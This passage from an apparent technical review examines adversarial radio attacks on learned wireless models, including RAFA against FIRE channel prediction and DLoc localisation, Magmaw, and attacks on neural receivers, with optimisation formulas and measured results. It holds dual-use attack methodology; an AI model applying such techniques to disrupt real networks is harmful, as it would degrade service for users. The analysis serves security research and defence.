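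These averages cover perturbations from 40 dB to 5 dB below the signal, and results differed greatly between models. The limits also didn't always reduce the attacks' success. Attempts to make a model mistake one person for another rarely succeeded even without the limits, and with the limits, their success rate on one dataset rose from 2.2 to 5.4 percent. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes added the perturbations digitally to recorded measurements because a receiver's gain control and synchronisation do not provide the gradients that such an attack needs. The percentages therefore do not measure success over the air.

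### An example with one complex number

Suppose a model reads one complex number and answers A if its real part is above 0.8, and B otherwise. Without an attack, the station receives $1+j$ and the model correctly answers A. The attacker sends $z=-0.3$, assuming that its channel is $g=1$. If so, the attack works with a received power 13.5 dB below the user's, or less than 5 percent of it. With other channels the same transmission fails:

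| Attacker's actual channel | Number received | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $0.7+j$ | B, wrong |
| $j$ | $1+0.7j$ | A |
| $-1$ | $1.3+j$ | A, by a wider margin |
| $0.5$ | $0.85+j$ | A |

In the third row, where the attacker's path is half a wavelength longer than assumed, the attack makes the correct answer safer.

If the attacker knows the strength of its channel but not the phase $\theta$, the real part becomes $1-0.3\cos\theta$. This falls below 0.8 for 27 percent of all phases, or 39 percent with four times the power. The share can never exceed half, because the other phases push the real part away from the boundary. A larger model with curved boundaries may have weaknesses on several sides, which would improve the attacker's chances. Knowing the model's weights would still let the attacker push harder than random noise of the same power, but the direction of the push would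 depend on the unknown phase.

How much the unknown channel and timing matter depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants the station to choose a particular beam must cause an error in a particular direction. Spoiling a channel estimate is easier, because an error in any direction makes the estimate worse. RAFA, the attack system that Liu and colleagues built in 2023, addresses both unknowns with real radios.

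### Which limits replace invisibility?

Image attackers usually try to make changes too small for a person to notice. Nobody looks at the samples inside a receiver, so this standard has no direct equivalent in radio. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, proposed the noise level as a substitute. They call a perturbation nearly imperceptible if its power is no greater than that of the noise. In decibels, the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is

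$$\text{PNR} = \text{PSR} + \text{SNR}$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. A perturbation with a PSR of −10 dB is as strong as the noise on a link with an SNR of 10 dB, but ten times as strong on a link with an SNR of 20 dB. By this standard, an attack of fixed PSR is easier to hide on a poor link. But a signal below the noise is not necessarily undetectable. A receiver can average many symbols, which weakens the noise but not a perturbation that repeats in the same phase.

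A radio attacker must also control the signal's spectral shape, which is how its energy is distributed across frequencies. An image attacker can make neighbouring pixels differ sharply, but abrupt changes between neighbouring samples of a radio wave spread its energy over a wide band. The victim's receiver filters out the energy that falls outside its own band, and other receivers may detect it. Adesina and colleagues describe attackers who try to preserve the spectral shape of the signal they alter.

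The attacker may also need the victim's data to get through. In *Hacking the Waveform* (2020), Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues argue that a receiver discards packets it cannot decode, which makes an attack on a classifier of those packets pointless. In *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning* (2020), a workshop paper, they wrote this limit into the attacker's optimisation problem. In simplified notation, the attacker solves

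$$\min_z\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f_c(y_s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{BER}(y_s)\le B_{\max},\quad \|z\|^2\le E_{\max}$$

Here $f_c$ is the model's confidence in the correct class $c$, and $y_1$ to $y_S$ are different received signals that include the same perturbation $z$. BER is the bit error rate, the share of bits that arrive wrong. The attacker looks for one perturbation $z$ that lowers this confidence over many inputs without causing too many bit errors or using too much energy.

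The requirement that the signal can still be decoded suits attacks on a model that classifies signals alongside an ordinary receiver. Someone attacking a neural receiver may instead want decoding to fail. Error correction hinders that attack by repairing some of the damage, but it helps someone attacking a classifier by keeping the link working.

### Printed objects and sounds in a room

An image model receives an adversarial input unchanged when the input is a file, but not when it is a photograph. A camera may capture a printed pattern from another angle, in different light or out of focus, and ordinary adversarial images often stop working under such changes. Restuccia and colleagues contrast radio with computer vision on the grounds that an image model receives the input unchanged, so their contrast applies only to files.

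Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by averaging over transformations, a method they call expectation over transformation. In place of one known view, the attacker chooses a range $T$ of possible views and solves

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(c\mid t(x'))\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]\le\varepsilon$$

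Here $x$ is the original picture or surface pattern, $x'$ is the altered one, $t$ is a randomly drawn transformation and $c$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants. The function $d$ measures the visible difference between $x$ and $x'$ after the transformation. At each step the algorithm draws several transformations, computes how $x'$ should change to raise the probability of $c$ under each one, and changes $x'$ in the average direction. The final pattern works across many views, though it may not be the best for any single one.

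Athalye and colleagues tested the method in simulation on 1,000 images, with random rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the model assigned the attacker's chosen label to 96.4 percent of the transformed versions. They then 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make the model classify it as a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the model did so 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and classified the turtle correctly twice. The model classified a baseball as an espresso, as intended, in 59 photographs. Making an attack robust to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

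Sound in a room behaves more like radio than images do. A microphone picks up the direct sound together with echoes from walls and furniture, just as an antenna receives delayed copies of a radio wave. The wavelengths can also be similar, at about 8.6 cm for both sound at 4 kHz and radio at 3.5 GHz. Attackers who want a speech recogniser to detect a false command played through a loudspeaker can design the clip by averaging over many recorded or simulated rooms, so that it works in a room they have not measured. They can also make the added sound hard for people to hear by placing it beneath louder sounds of similar frequency.

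A radio attacker can average in the same way, over the user's data, both channels, the timing and the noise:

$$\max_{\|z\|^2\le E_{\max}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,h,g,\tau,n}\Big[L\big(f(P(hx+gz+n)),\,t\big)\Big]$$

In this formula $t$ is the correct output, as in the earlier definition of an adversarial example, and $\tau$ is the error in arrival time, which changes $g$ from one subcarrier to the next. The formula resembles the one for printed objects, but the attacker's position is different:

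| Setting | What the attacker controls | What changes it on the way | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image file | Every pixel | Nothing | Visible difference |
| Printed object | The pattern on the surface | Viewpoint, light, printer and camera | Visible difference |
| Sound clip | Usually the whole clip | Loudspeaker, echoes and microphone | Audible difference |
| Radio perturbation | Only the added wave | The attacker's channel, timing and preprocessing | Power, spectrum and sometimes decoding |

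The maker of an adversarial 3D-printed turtle designs the pattern for a known object, and a change in the camera's viewpoint affects the object and pattern together. In an attack on another user's uplink, the legitimate signal and the perturbation come from different places and travel through different channels before they add together at the base station. An attacker who plays a sound while another person is speaking faces a similar situation, but one who plays a complete prepared clip does not.

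A radio channel can also multiply the perturbation by any complex number, including $-1$, whereas lighting can weaken the contrast of a printed pattern but does not normally swap light and dark. Many speech recognisers first measure the strength of the sound in each frequency band, which discards much of the phase, but a channel estimator has to preserve the phase because it is part of the estimate.

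The radio attacker also has some advantages. The standards publish the pilots and the structure of each transmission, and a software-defined radio can produce a waveform far more accurately than a 3D printer can reproduce colours. Athalye and colleagues had to include printing errors among the transformations their attack averaged over. A fixed attacker in a quiet place may also have a stable channel that it can measure, so it needs to average over a much smaller range of channels.

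### How attacks on modulation classifiers developed

Much of the early research was on attacks against modulation classifiers. These models do not decode a phone's data, but they were convenient to study because a dataset and code were publicly available. Successive experiments show how much an attack's success depends on what happens to the signal between the attacker and the model.

Sadeghi and Larsson used a convolutional network and 220,000 simulated signals from 11 modulation types, each with 128 complex samples. For each signal, their white-box algorithm computed the gradient towards every class, searched for the smallest step in each direction that would change the network's answer, and kept the smallest of these steps. With perturbations about as strong as the noise, the attack could make the network misclassify every signal at all three signal-to-noise ratios in the comparison.

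They then developed an attack that does not require knowing the current signal. Their algorithm collects the harmful directions for a sample of signals and extracts the first principal component, the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among them. In a timing test with 50 signals, this took 0.3 seconds on a consumer graphics card, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for an earlier method from image research. At a PSR of −10 dB, this universal perturbation halved the classifier's accuracy and reduced it far more than random noise of the same power. A version computed on a different type of network, then shifted randomly in time, worked almost as well.

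These results suggest that an attacker needs neither access to the model nor precise timing. But Sadeghi and Larsson added the perturbation directly to the classifier's input, without simulating the radio channel between the attacker and the receiver. Their time shifts were circular, so samples pushed off the end reappeared at the beginning, and the phase did not change. The test therefore covered only one part of the synchronisation problem. The following year, in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) studied the same threat to models that read raw radio samples.

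*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) used the same classifier and dataset as Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) but sent the perturbation through a simulated fading channel. At low power, the 2018 attack then barely reduced accuracy. The channel had changed the perturbation's strength and phase, so the perturbation no longer pushed the input towards a wrong class.

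Kim and colleagues compared several ways to compensate for the channel. The obvious one is to divide the desired perturbation by the channel, so that it arrives in the intended form, but this wastes power wherever the channel is weak. Suppose the attacker wants equal perturbations to arrive on two samples whose channels have strengths 1 and 0.1. Division puts 99 percent of the power into the sample with the weaker channel. A better method multiplies the perturbation by the channel's complex conjugate, which corrects the phase and puts most of the power where the channel is strong. Here, it delivers about 50 times as much power to the receiver as division does. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, the conjugate method clearly outperformed division.

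They also varied what the attacker knew. Knowing the exact channel was more useful than knowing the exact signal. A universal perturbation built from 40 earlier signals, with exact knowledge of the attacker's channel, beat one computed for the current signal with only statistical knowledge of the channel. When the surrogate model had one more hidden layer than the target, the attack was only about as effective at high power as one that ignored the channel. This result is much less encouraging for a black-box attacker than Sadeghi and Larsson's earlier one.

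Another finding was that a perturbation designed for the channel to one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. A perturbation designed for both receivers could mislead them, but the attacker needed to know both channels. An attack on one base station would therefore not automatically work on its neighbours.

The simulations by Kim and colleagues still favoured the attacker in some ways, since its signal arrived perfectly synchronized and every radio had one antenna. They may also have been too hard on the attacker in another way, because the channel model gives each of the 128 samples its own coefficient, whereas the channel between slow-moving radios would hardly change over such a short signal. Kim and colleagues also tried randomized smoothing, a defence that trains a classifier on noisy copies of its inputs.

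In simulations for a workshop paper, Restuccia and colleagues did not assume synchrony. Their white-box attacker repeated a short sequence over the user's signal without aligning the two precisely. The attacker computed the sequence on one set of signals and applied it to another. The target was a classifier for 24 modulation types with an accuracy of 60 percent before the attack. The attack cut this accuracy to about a third of its original level without fading, and to about half with fading and a strong signal. The attacker could rarely make the classifier report analogue AM or FM. Restuccia and colleagues did not measure bit errors in these tests because they worked with fixed datasets, so the results do not show whether the user's data would still have got through.

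*Hacking the Waveform* added an experiment with real radios, but it targeted a different kind of model, a radio fingerprinting network, which identifies individual transmitters by tiny imperfections in their circuits. The 2022 journal version of *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning* describes the laboratory as an office of about 208 square metres with 64 antennas hanging from the ceiling. Five radios of the same model sent identical Wi-Fi signals, and the network identified the sender correctly 59 percent of the time.

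Five other radios then tried to imitate the legitimate ones. When they sent their own ordinary signals, the network mistook them for the intended radio 20 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing among five. Replaying recordings of the legitimate radios raised this to only 30 percent. Restuccia and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the channel, although the replaying radios also added their own imperfections.

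Their trained attack did much better. It passes the attacker's packets through an adjustable filter that makes each outgoing sample a weighted sum of the current and previous samples. During training, the attacker transmits packets, reads the target network's confidence in each possible sender and adjusts the weights. With a tight limit on the weights, the attack failed, and the network assigned all the attacker's signals to a single radio. A looser limit gave a success rate of 79 percent, and a longer filter with a still looser limit reached 97 percent.

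This was a black-box attack in that the attacker did not know the network's weights, but it did receive detailed scores from the target, which an outsider could not expect from a base station. Restuccia and colleagues suggest using acknowledgements of received packets as cruder feedback. The attacker also sent complete packets of its own instead of adding a perturbation to someone else's. The whole input therefore passed through one channel, as with the printed turtle, so the 97 percent result is little evidence of how well an attacker could do the harder task of disturbing another user's signal.

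Experimenters have also attacked modulation classifiers over the air with universal perturbations, including from a transmitter other than the one whose signal the classifier reads. A more recent system, Magmaw, targets a wider range of learned radio systems with universal perturbations meant to work whatever type of data the signal carries. Security Boulevard's *Magmaw* (2025) reports that a real-time attack platform built from software-defined radios significantly reduced performance even when the target used strong defences.

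## Can one small radio mislead a base station's model without seeing its input?

RAFA (Radio Frequency Attack), which Liu and colleagues presented in April 2023, disturbs learned radio models with a crafted signal from a single antenna. The attacker cannot see the signal that reaches the base station, does not coordinate with any other device, and does not know when the user's transmission begins. In a laboratory, the attack still made a channel-prediction network's error about two and a half times as large.

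Liu and colleagues describe RAFA as, to their knowledge, the first hardware platform for adversarial attacks on learned wireless systems. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as one, since Restuccia and colleagues had already sent crafted packets between real radios in 2020. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, a 2025 survey, also lists two conference papers from 2022 that attacked Wi-Fi sensing, one of which has "physical-world attack" in its title. RAFA's more specific contribution was an over-the-air test against a model designed for cellular base stations, in which the attacker disturbed someone else's signal.

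### Two models that read channel estimates

The first target, FIRE, came partly from the same researchers. In *FIRE*, Liu, Singh and colleagues proposed a way for an FDD base station to predict the downlink channel from the uplink channel, so that phones don't have to report it. For a station with 64 antennas, eight users and a 10 MHz band, they estimated that these reports take 3 megabits per second at walking speed and 54 in moving cars. The band carries between 2 and 70 megabits per second in total.

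The prediction is possible because uplink and downlink signals travel along the same physical paths. If path $i$ has length $d_i$ and attenuation $\alpha_i$, the channel at frequency $f$ is

$$h(f) \propto \sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-j2\pi d_i f/c}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A change of frequency changes only the phases in which the paths add up. In principle, a station could work out every length and attenuation from the uplink and then calculate the downlink. But an error of half a centimetre at 3 GHz turns a path's phase by about 0.3 radians, which is enough to make the result too inaccurate for multi-antenna transmission. FIRE therefore skips the paths. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder condenses the uplink channel into a short random code and a decoder turns the code into a downlink channel.

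Channel SNR measures the prediction's accuracy as the power of the true channel divided by the power of the prediction's error. Liu and colleagues state in the FIRE paper that multi-antenna transmission requires a channel SNR of 15 to 20 dB.

DLoc, the second target, locates a Wi-Fi user indoors. According to *Deep Learning based Wireless Localization for Indoor Navigation* (2020), it converts the channel measured at each access point into a heatmap of likely angles and distances and redraws it on a common floor plan. A neural network then estimates the user's position from all the heatmaps. The clock in the user's phone doesn't match those of the access points, and this alone can shift objects in a heatmap by 10 to 15 m. One part of the network therefore learns to make the heatmaps agree while another finds the user. The DLoc paper reports a median error of 65 cm.

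Both models depend on the preamble, a publicly known sequence at the start of a Wi-Fi packet that serves as a pilot. As in the older attack with copied pilots, the attacker transmits while the user is sending the preamble. It sends the preamble's symbol multiplied by a chosen number $v$, which changes the station's estimate from $h$ to $h+gv$, where $g$ is again the attacker's own channel. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the user's data.

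### Building a signal for an unknown input

RAFA's attacker computes a universal perturbation, which has to work on many possible user channels. The attacker collects example channels similar to the model's training data and looks for one signal that makes the predictions worse on average. This works only if the examples share weaknesses. If the most harmful directions for three channels lie at 0, 40 and −50 degrees, a push in their average direction keeps about 80 percent of the full effect. But if two channels had opposite directions, a push that harmed one prediction would improve the other.

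The attacker must also allow for what happens on the way to the model. In the notation used earlier, with $P$ for preprocessing, $f$ for the model and $t$ for the correct output, RAFA's problem is

$$\max_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(P(\mathbf{H}+T(v))),\,t\big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad |v_k|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every subcarrier } k$$

$$T(v)_k = \mathbf{g}_k v_k\, e^{j\varphi} e^{-j2\pi f_k\Delta t} + \mathbf{n}_k$$

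Here $\mathbf{H}$ holds the user's channel for every antenna and subcarrier. The average runs over example channels, random phases $\varphi$, random delays $\Delta t$ and noise. The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to each subcarrier separately, so the attacker cannot put all its power into one frequency.

The phase $\varphi$ is random because the attacker's oscillator drifts relative to the user's. The delay is random because the attacker does not try to align with the start of the preamble. Instead, RAFA transmits copies of the perturbation back to back, so any stretch as long as one copy contains the whole perturbation, starting at a different point. In OFDM, this shift adds a phase that grows steadily from one subcarrier to the next. With Wi-Fi subcarriers 312.5 kHz apart, a delay of 0.8 microseconds adds a quarter of a cycle at each step. The attacker does not need fast timing hardware, but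 does need a perturbation that works for every such delay.

RAFA's attacker can tolerate an unknown phase because an error in any direction serves its purpose. Suppose the prediction already has an error $e$, and the perturbation adds $ae^{j\varphi}$. Averaged over all phases, the squared error is

$$|e|^2+|a|^2$$

The result is larger than before, although the two errors partly cancel at some phases. The attacker therefore looks across the subcarriers for patterns that the model turns into a large $a$.

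The attacker learns its own channel $\mathbf{g}$ by listening to the router's beacons, which are announcements sent at regular intervals. This relies on reciprocity, meaning that the channel is the same in both directions. The router and the attacker's radio transmit at different powers, so the attacker corrects for the difference, using public regulatory filings for the router's power and the data sheet for its own radio's.

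In preprocessing, FIRE standardises each channel's strength, phase and slope, and DLoc draws heatmaps. Some of these steps round numbers or pick the largest value. Gradients cannot pass through such steps, so an attacker could not trace a change in the model's output back to the transmitted signal. Liu and colleagues replaced those steps with smooth approximations.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm runs projected gradient descent on batches of example channels, averaging the loss at each step over several combinations of phase, delay and noise. Against FIRE, they used ten combinations and ten steps per batch, and made three passes, each using a random tenth of the data.

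### FIRE in a 10 by 7 m laboratory

An Asus Wi-Fi router with four antennas served as the base station, in a room with metal cupboards and other reflectors. A software-defined radio with one antenna acted as the user and sent Wi-Fi packets in the 5 GHz band from 16 positions. The attacker stayed in one place and used a single antenna for both a Wi-Fi receiver, which measured the beacons, and another software-defined radio, which transmitted the perturbation.

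At each position, Liu and colleagues ran five rounds with three ten-second signals: RAFA's perturbation, a universal perturbation computed without accounting for the radio channel, and random Gaussian noise. They recorded 8,000 channel estimates per position for each signal. The FIRE model was a reconstruction, trained in the same room, with more layers than the original.

With the amplitude limit at 20 percent of the average user channel, RAFA lowered FIRE's channel SNR by 4.06 dB from 17.8 dB, and by at least 7.15 dB in the worst tenth of cases. Noise under the same limit lowered it by about 2 dB, and the universal perturbation without radio modelling lowered it slightly less than the noise did. Liu and colleagues calculated from these SNRs that spectral efficiency, the data rate per unit of spectrum, fell by 26.85 percent with RAFA, 14.49 percent with the universal perturbation and 13.09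 percent with noise. RAFA's reduction in SNR grew from 2.14 dB at a 15 percent limit to 7.4 dB at 25 percent.

The limit applies to amplitude, and power grows with the square of amplitude. Liu and colleagues also measured the attack's average power at the base station as a share of the user's average power there. The table converts their figures to PSR.

| Amplitude limit | Power against FIRE | PSR | Power against DLoc | PSR |
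|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | −18.2 dB | 1.3% | −18.9 dB |
| 20% | 4.7% | −13.3 dB | 8.6% | −10.7 dB |
| 30% | 8.6% | −10.7 dB | 20.2% | −6.9 dB |
| 40% | 14.7% | −8.3 dB | 34.6% | −4.6 dB |
| 50% | 12.0% | −9.2 dB | 51.8% | −2.9 dB |

The dip in the FIRE column at 50 percent is possible because a higher limit lets the attacker concentrate on a few strong subcarriers.

At −13.3 dB, the attack on FIRE was weak, but the comparison with noise favours RAFA. Both signals had the same peak limit, but not necessarily the same average power. When complex Gaussian noise covers 50 subcarriers, the strongest one typically has about 4.5 times the average power. Noise that keeps its strongest subcarrier under the limit therefore typically uses less than a quarter of the power the limit allows, whereas a crafted signal can keep every subcarrier near the limit. Liu and colleagues don't report the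 noise's power, so some of RAFA's twofold advantage may come from transmitting more energy.

The study also does not compare FIRE with a station that uses no neural network, but its figures allow a rough comparison. In the main test, the perturbation put an error worth 4.7 percent of the channel's power into the uplink estimate, and the error in FIRE's prediction rose by 2.5 points, from about 1.7 to 4.2 percent. A conventional TDD station uses the uplink estimate directly for the downlink, so it would have had the full 4.7 percent error and a channel SNR of at most 13.3 dB, slightly worse than FIRE's 13.7. In a simulation with the limit at 30 percent, an error of 8.6 percent in FIRE's input added about 8 percent to the error in its prediction.

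These calculations are approximate because they treat averages of decibels as averages of power and ignore FIRE's rescaling of the channels. They still suggest that FIRE passed on the error without amplifying it. The experiment shows that a weak signal can push a learned predictor below the accuracy that multi-antenna transmission needs, but not that the predictor is more fragile than the equations it would replace.

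### DLoc in simulation

Testing DLoc in a new room requires a robot that records the user's true position. Liu and colleagues did not have one, so they ran a trace-driven simulation of the attack, using recorded channels from the original project. They drew the attacker's channel to each access point at random from the same recordings and added random phases and delays. The attacker had one antenna, and the access points had 16 receiving antennas, four at each of four access points.

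Their retrained model had a median error of 1.04 m before the attack, more than the 65 cm in the DLoc paper. With the limit at 50 percent, RAFA raised the error by 0.71 m, and in 30 percent of cases it added more than a metre. The paper's baseline figures are inconsistent. The introduction gives an increase of 2 cm for Gaussian noise, but the detailed results give 2 cm for the universal perturbation without radio modelling and 8 cm for the noise, so the figure in the introduction is probably for the wrong baseline. RAFA raised the error far more than either baseline, though the noise again had the same peak limit as RAFA but not necessarily the same power.

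The attack on DLoc arrived at 51.8 percent of the user's received power. Under the path-loss formula from the link-budget example, an ordinary phone could reach that level from about 1.2 times the user's distance. The power figures also fit the suspicion about the noise comparison. From the 20 percent limit upwards, they are close to twice the square of the limit, as expected if the limit applied separately to the real and imaginary parts and the perturbation was at the maximum almost everywhere.

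Adams (2023) writes in a university news article, *CS Researchers Highlight Vulnerabilities in AI-powered Wireless Networks*, that RAFA can raise location errors by several metres, much more than the median result. Liu and colleagues compare the damage with the needs of self-driving cars, which can be sensitive to errors of 10 cm. But a system with an error of 1.04 m would be unsuitable for self-driving cars even without an attacker.

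### Which parts of the method mattered

Liu and colleagues removed parts of RAFA in turn to see how much each contributed. Against FIRE, ignoring the attacker's own channel $\mathbf{g}$ reduced the attack's effect by 59.5 percent. The same reduction in the main result would leave a drop of about 1.6 dB, which is smaller than the drop caused by random noise. Ignoring phase and timing reduced the effect by only 7.5 percent.

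They attribute the second result to FIRE's preprocessing, which removes phase offsets. This explanation is incomplete, because preprocessing acts on the sum of the two signals and cannot remove the phase difference between them. Suppose there are one subcarrier and two antennas, with a user channel of $(1, 1)$ and a perturbation that arrives as $(0.2, -0.2)$. FIRE's preprocessing divides by the first antenna's value, so the second becomes $0.8/1.2$, or 0.67, instead of 1. If the perturbation's phase is reversed, the result is $1.2/0.8$, or 1.5. The model's input depends on the phase, but it is wrong in both cases. A more likely reason for the small loss is that an error in any direction served the attacker.

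The order was reversed for DLoc. Ignoring phase and timing removed 73.4 percent of the effect, leaving an increase of about 19 cm. Liu and colleagues explain that DLoc combines signals from four places, so misalignment matters more when the perturbation reaches several routers. An attacker therefore can't tell in advance which part of the radio channel it can safely ignore.

### What it costs not to know the input or the model

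In a simulator, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the exact channel estimate about to enter FIRE, which it could not have in practice. They computed a new perturbation for each estimate, still allowing for random phase and delay. At a limit of 30 percent, channel SNR fell by 10.97 dB, compared with 7.77 dB for the universal perturbation, so the fully informed attacker caused about twice as much error. At least in this set-up, keeping the user's channel hidden gives a station modest protection.

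Most of RAFA's tests assumed that the attacker knows the model's weights. For the black-box test, Liu and colleagues computed the perturbation on a substitute model. Both models were variational autoencoders, but the substitute had four fewer layers, different layer sizes and an extra normalisation step. They trained it on separate data from the same laboratory, then applied the perturbation to the real model in a trace-driven simulation. At a perturbation limit of 25 percent, SNR fell by 5.7 dB, only 0.5 dB less than with full knowledge of the model.

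The method works when two networks trained for the same task on similar data develop similar weaknesses. The small loss is encouraging for an attacker, but an outsider might lack the advantages available here. The substitute's training data came from the target's own room, and the attacker knew the model type and the preprocessing.

Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could gather training data by overhearing the user, but an eavesdropper receives the user's signal through a different channel. Training a substitute for FIRE requires matching uplink and downlink channels for the station's own antennas. An attacker could collect these by carrying a radio around a room where the equipment is accessible, as the experimenters did, but this would be much harder for a rooftop mast. A dishonest phone could measure its downlink channels but would still lack the station's uplink measurements.

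Later researchers have used substitute models to attack receivers that keep learning during operation. In *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024), the attacker perturbs the pilots without knowledge of the target. The receiver uses those pilots to update its weights, so the attack also makes it adapt less well to new channels. RAFA does not change the weights, and its direct effect on the model's input ends when the transmission stops.

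### From a Wi-Fi router to a cellular base station

RAFA depends on reciprocity, which holds in Wi-Fi but not in the FDD networks that FIRE is meant for. An attacker there can overhear the station's downlink, but its perturbation would travel on the uplink frequency, through a different channel. Suppose the attacker's signal reaches the station along two equally strong paths whose lengths differ by 1.5 m. If the two copies add in phase at the downlink frequency, they cancel at an uplink frequency 100 MHz away, so an attacker relying on the downlink would wrongly expect a strong uplink channel.

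The test against FIRE, a model for FDD networks, therefore gave the attacker information that it would not have in such a network. In a TDD network, the attacker could get this information through reciprocity, but the base station could also use reciprocity and would not need FIRE. Judging by the test without $\mathbf{g}$, RAFA would be about as effective as noise if the attacker lacked this information.

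An attacker could try to predict its uplink channel from the downlink, much as FIRE does in the other direction, but it would again need uplink measurements from the station to train the predictor. It could also look for a single perturbation that works across many possible values of $\mathbf{g}$, but Liu and colleagues considered this impractical because the channel can change the perturbation almost without limit.

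Slow computation is another obstacle. A perturbation against FIRE took 13 seconds on average to compute on a low-end graphics card, and roughly 30 seconds with the settings of the main experiment. The FIRE paper gives typical coherence times (how long a channel stays nearly the same) of 50 milliseconds for a pedestrian and 2.5 milliseconds for a user in a vehicle. A walking attacker's channel would change hundreds of times before the perturbation was ready.

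The user's movement matters less, since a universal perturbation does not depend on the user's current channel. The attacker needs only its own path to the station to stay stable. In the laboratory, the attacker and the station were both fixed in place. An attacker in a parked car might also have a fairly stable path, but passing traffic could change it. Liu and colleagues did not test how quickly an old perturbation loses its effect. FIRE itself can keep up with a changing channel, because it makes a prediction in 0.3 milliseconds on a graphics card.

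Base stations can also have more antennas than the router Liu and colleagues attacked, which favours the defender. The router had four, while a massive MIMO station has 64 or more, and they acknowledge that more receiving antennas weaken their attacker. But they used only one attacking antenna and an inexpensive computer, and they expect attackers with several antennas to do more damage.

They also made a first attempt at a defence, by training FIRE on perturbed channels, which recovered part of the lost accuracy.

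### Later attacks over the air

Magmaw (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) drops several of RAFA's requirements, though it also transmits from a software-defined radio with one antenna. The attacker needs to know only the range of likely channels to the receiver, not the exact channel, and does not know which modulation the user has chosen or how the data are arranged on the subcarriers. Before the attack, Chang and colleagues train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into perturbations, against a group of substitute models under random channels, delays and phases. The attacker can then produce a new perturbation for each transmission, whereas RAFA has to repeat its calculation whenever the channel changes.

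Chang and colleagues criticise RAFA for attacking only the publicly known preamble, because a method built for the preamble does not work against neural-network receivers that process unknown data symbols. They also argue that RAFA's perturbations are too similar to one another, which makes them easier to recognise and remove.

Magmaw attacks pairs of neural networks that compress a picture, video, sound or text and encode it for transmission in one step. Chang and colleagues report that a perturbation 10 to 20 dB weaker than the user's signal at the receiver lowered image quality by up to 8.04 dB and video quality by up to 8.29 dB. At those maximums, the squared error is more than six times as large. When another model used the received material, for example to classify a video, the attack succeeded in up to 91.2 percent of cases. These are the attacker's best results, on laboratory systems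 that ordinary 5G base stations do not use. They do show that an attacker does not always need to know its channel exactly, which weakens one of the objections to RAFA. The approach has not been tested against FIRE's four antennas or a massive MIMO station.

Much of the other work concerns Wi-Fi sensing, in which a model recognises people or movements from changes in the channel. *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (2024) presents WiIntruder, a black-box attack that transmits universal perturbations into the room and varies them to avoid detection. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes write that most attacks on such models do not take the physics of the radio link into account. They name as exceptions WiIntruder, which they single out for its tolerance of timing errors, and WiCAM, a 2022 attack that uses a substitute model. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency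 Fingerprint Identification* (2025) cites further attacks on Wi-Fi gesture recognition and over-the-air attacks on Wi-Fi fingerprinting.

Experiments with cellular equipment have come closer to this setting. The testbed in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) runs open-source 4G and 5G software on real radios, with a controller and a jammer that interferes with a phone's uplink over the air. Such interference can change the input to a controller's model, but it does not show that a finely crafted perturbation survives the radio channel.

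Neural receivers have also been tested on working hardware, but so far without an attacker. *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a Digital Twin-Driven Site-Specific Neural Receiver* (2026) describes a 5G uplink in an indoor corridor, with a small computer and a software-defined radio at each end. It compares two neural receivers with a conventional one at five positions, using the same radio settings throughout. Saini and colleagues ran their attack on neural receivers entirely in a link simulator. Researchers could add a third radio to a testbed like the one in the corridor to test directly whether an attacker can do similar damage over the air, and whether a conventional receiver performs any better under the same signal.

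## Can a weak crafted signal stop a learned receiver from decoding?

A weak crafted signal can stop a learned receiver from decoding in simulation. Saini and colleagues made half of all data blocks fail with a crafted signal a tenth as strong as the user's. Random noise needed about seven times as much power to do the same. The standard attack had failed on the same receivers, but for a reason unrelated to their robustness.

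### The receivers under attack

*Has The Physical Layer Matured?* (2026) ranks neural receivers by how much of an ordinary receiver they replace, from a single block such as channel estimation up to the whole chain. The two that Saini and colleagues attacked lie in between: they turn the received grid into bit confidences but leave error correction to an ordinary LDPC decoder. The confidence for each bit is a log-likelihood ratio, which *Neural Augmentation of MIMO-OFDM Receivers for Universal LLR Reconstruction* (2026) defines as

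$$\ell = \log\frac{\Pr(\text{bit}=1\mid \mathbf{Y})}{\Pr(\text{bit}=0\mid \mathbf{Y})}$$

where $\mathbf{Y}$ is the received signal. A ratio of 2 means that the bit is a 1 with a probability of 88 percent, and a ratio of 10 means 99.995 percent. Negative ratios favour a 0 in the same way.

The first target, NeuralReceiver, comes with Nvidia's simulation software Sionna and has 4.86 million weights. The second, a reduced version of the DeepRx design, has 0.64 million. DeepRx receives a conventional channel estimate as an extra input, while NeuralReceiver must infer the channel itself.

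The LDPC code arranges the bits in overlapping groups, each of which must contain an even number of ones. For every bit in a group, the decoder computes which value the other bits imply, then combines the results from all the groups that contain the bit. It repeats this for ten rounds. In the simulation, each block had 1,392 message bits and 1,392 redundant bits, sent in QPSK over a link with little noise. A block fails if any message bit is still wrong after the last round.

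### Why the standard attack did no better than noise

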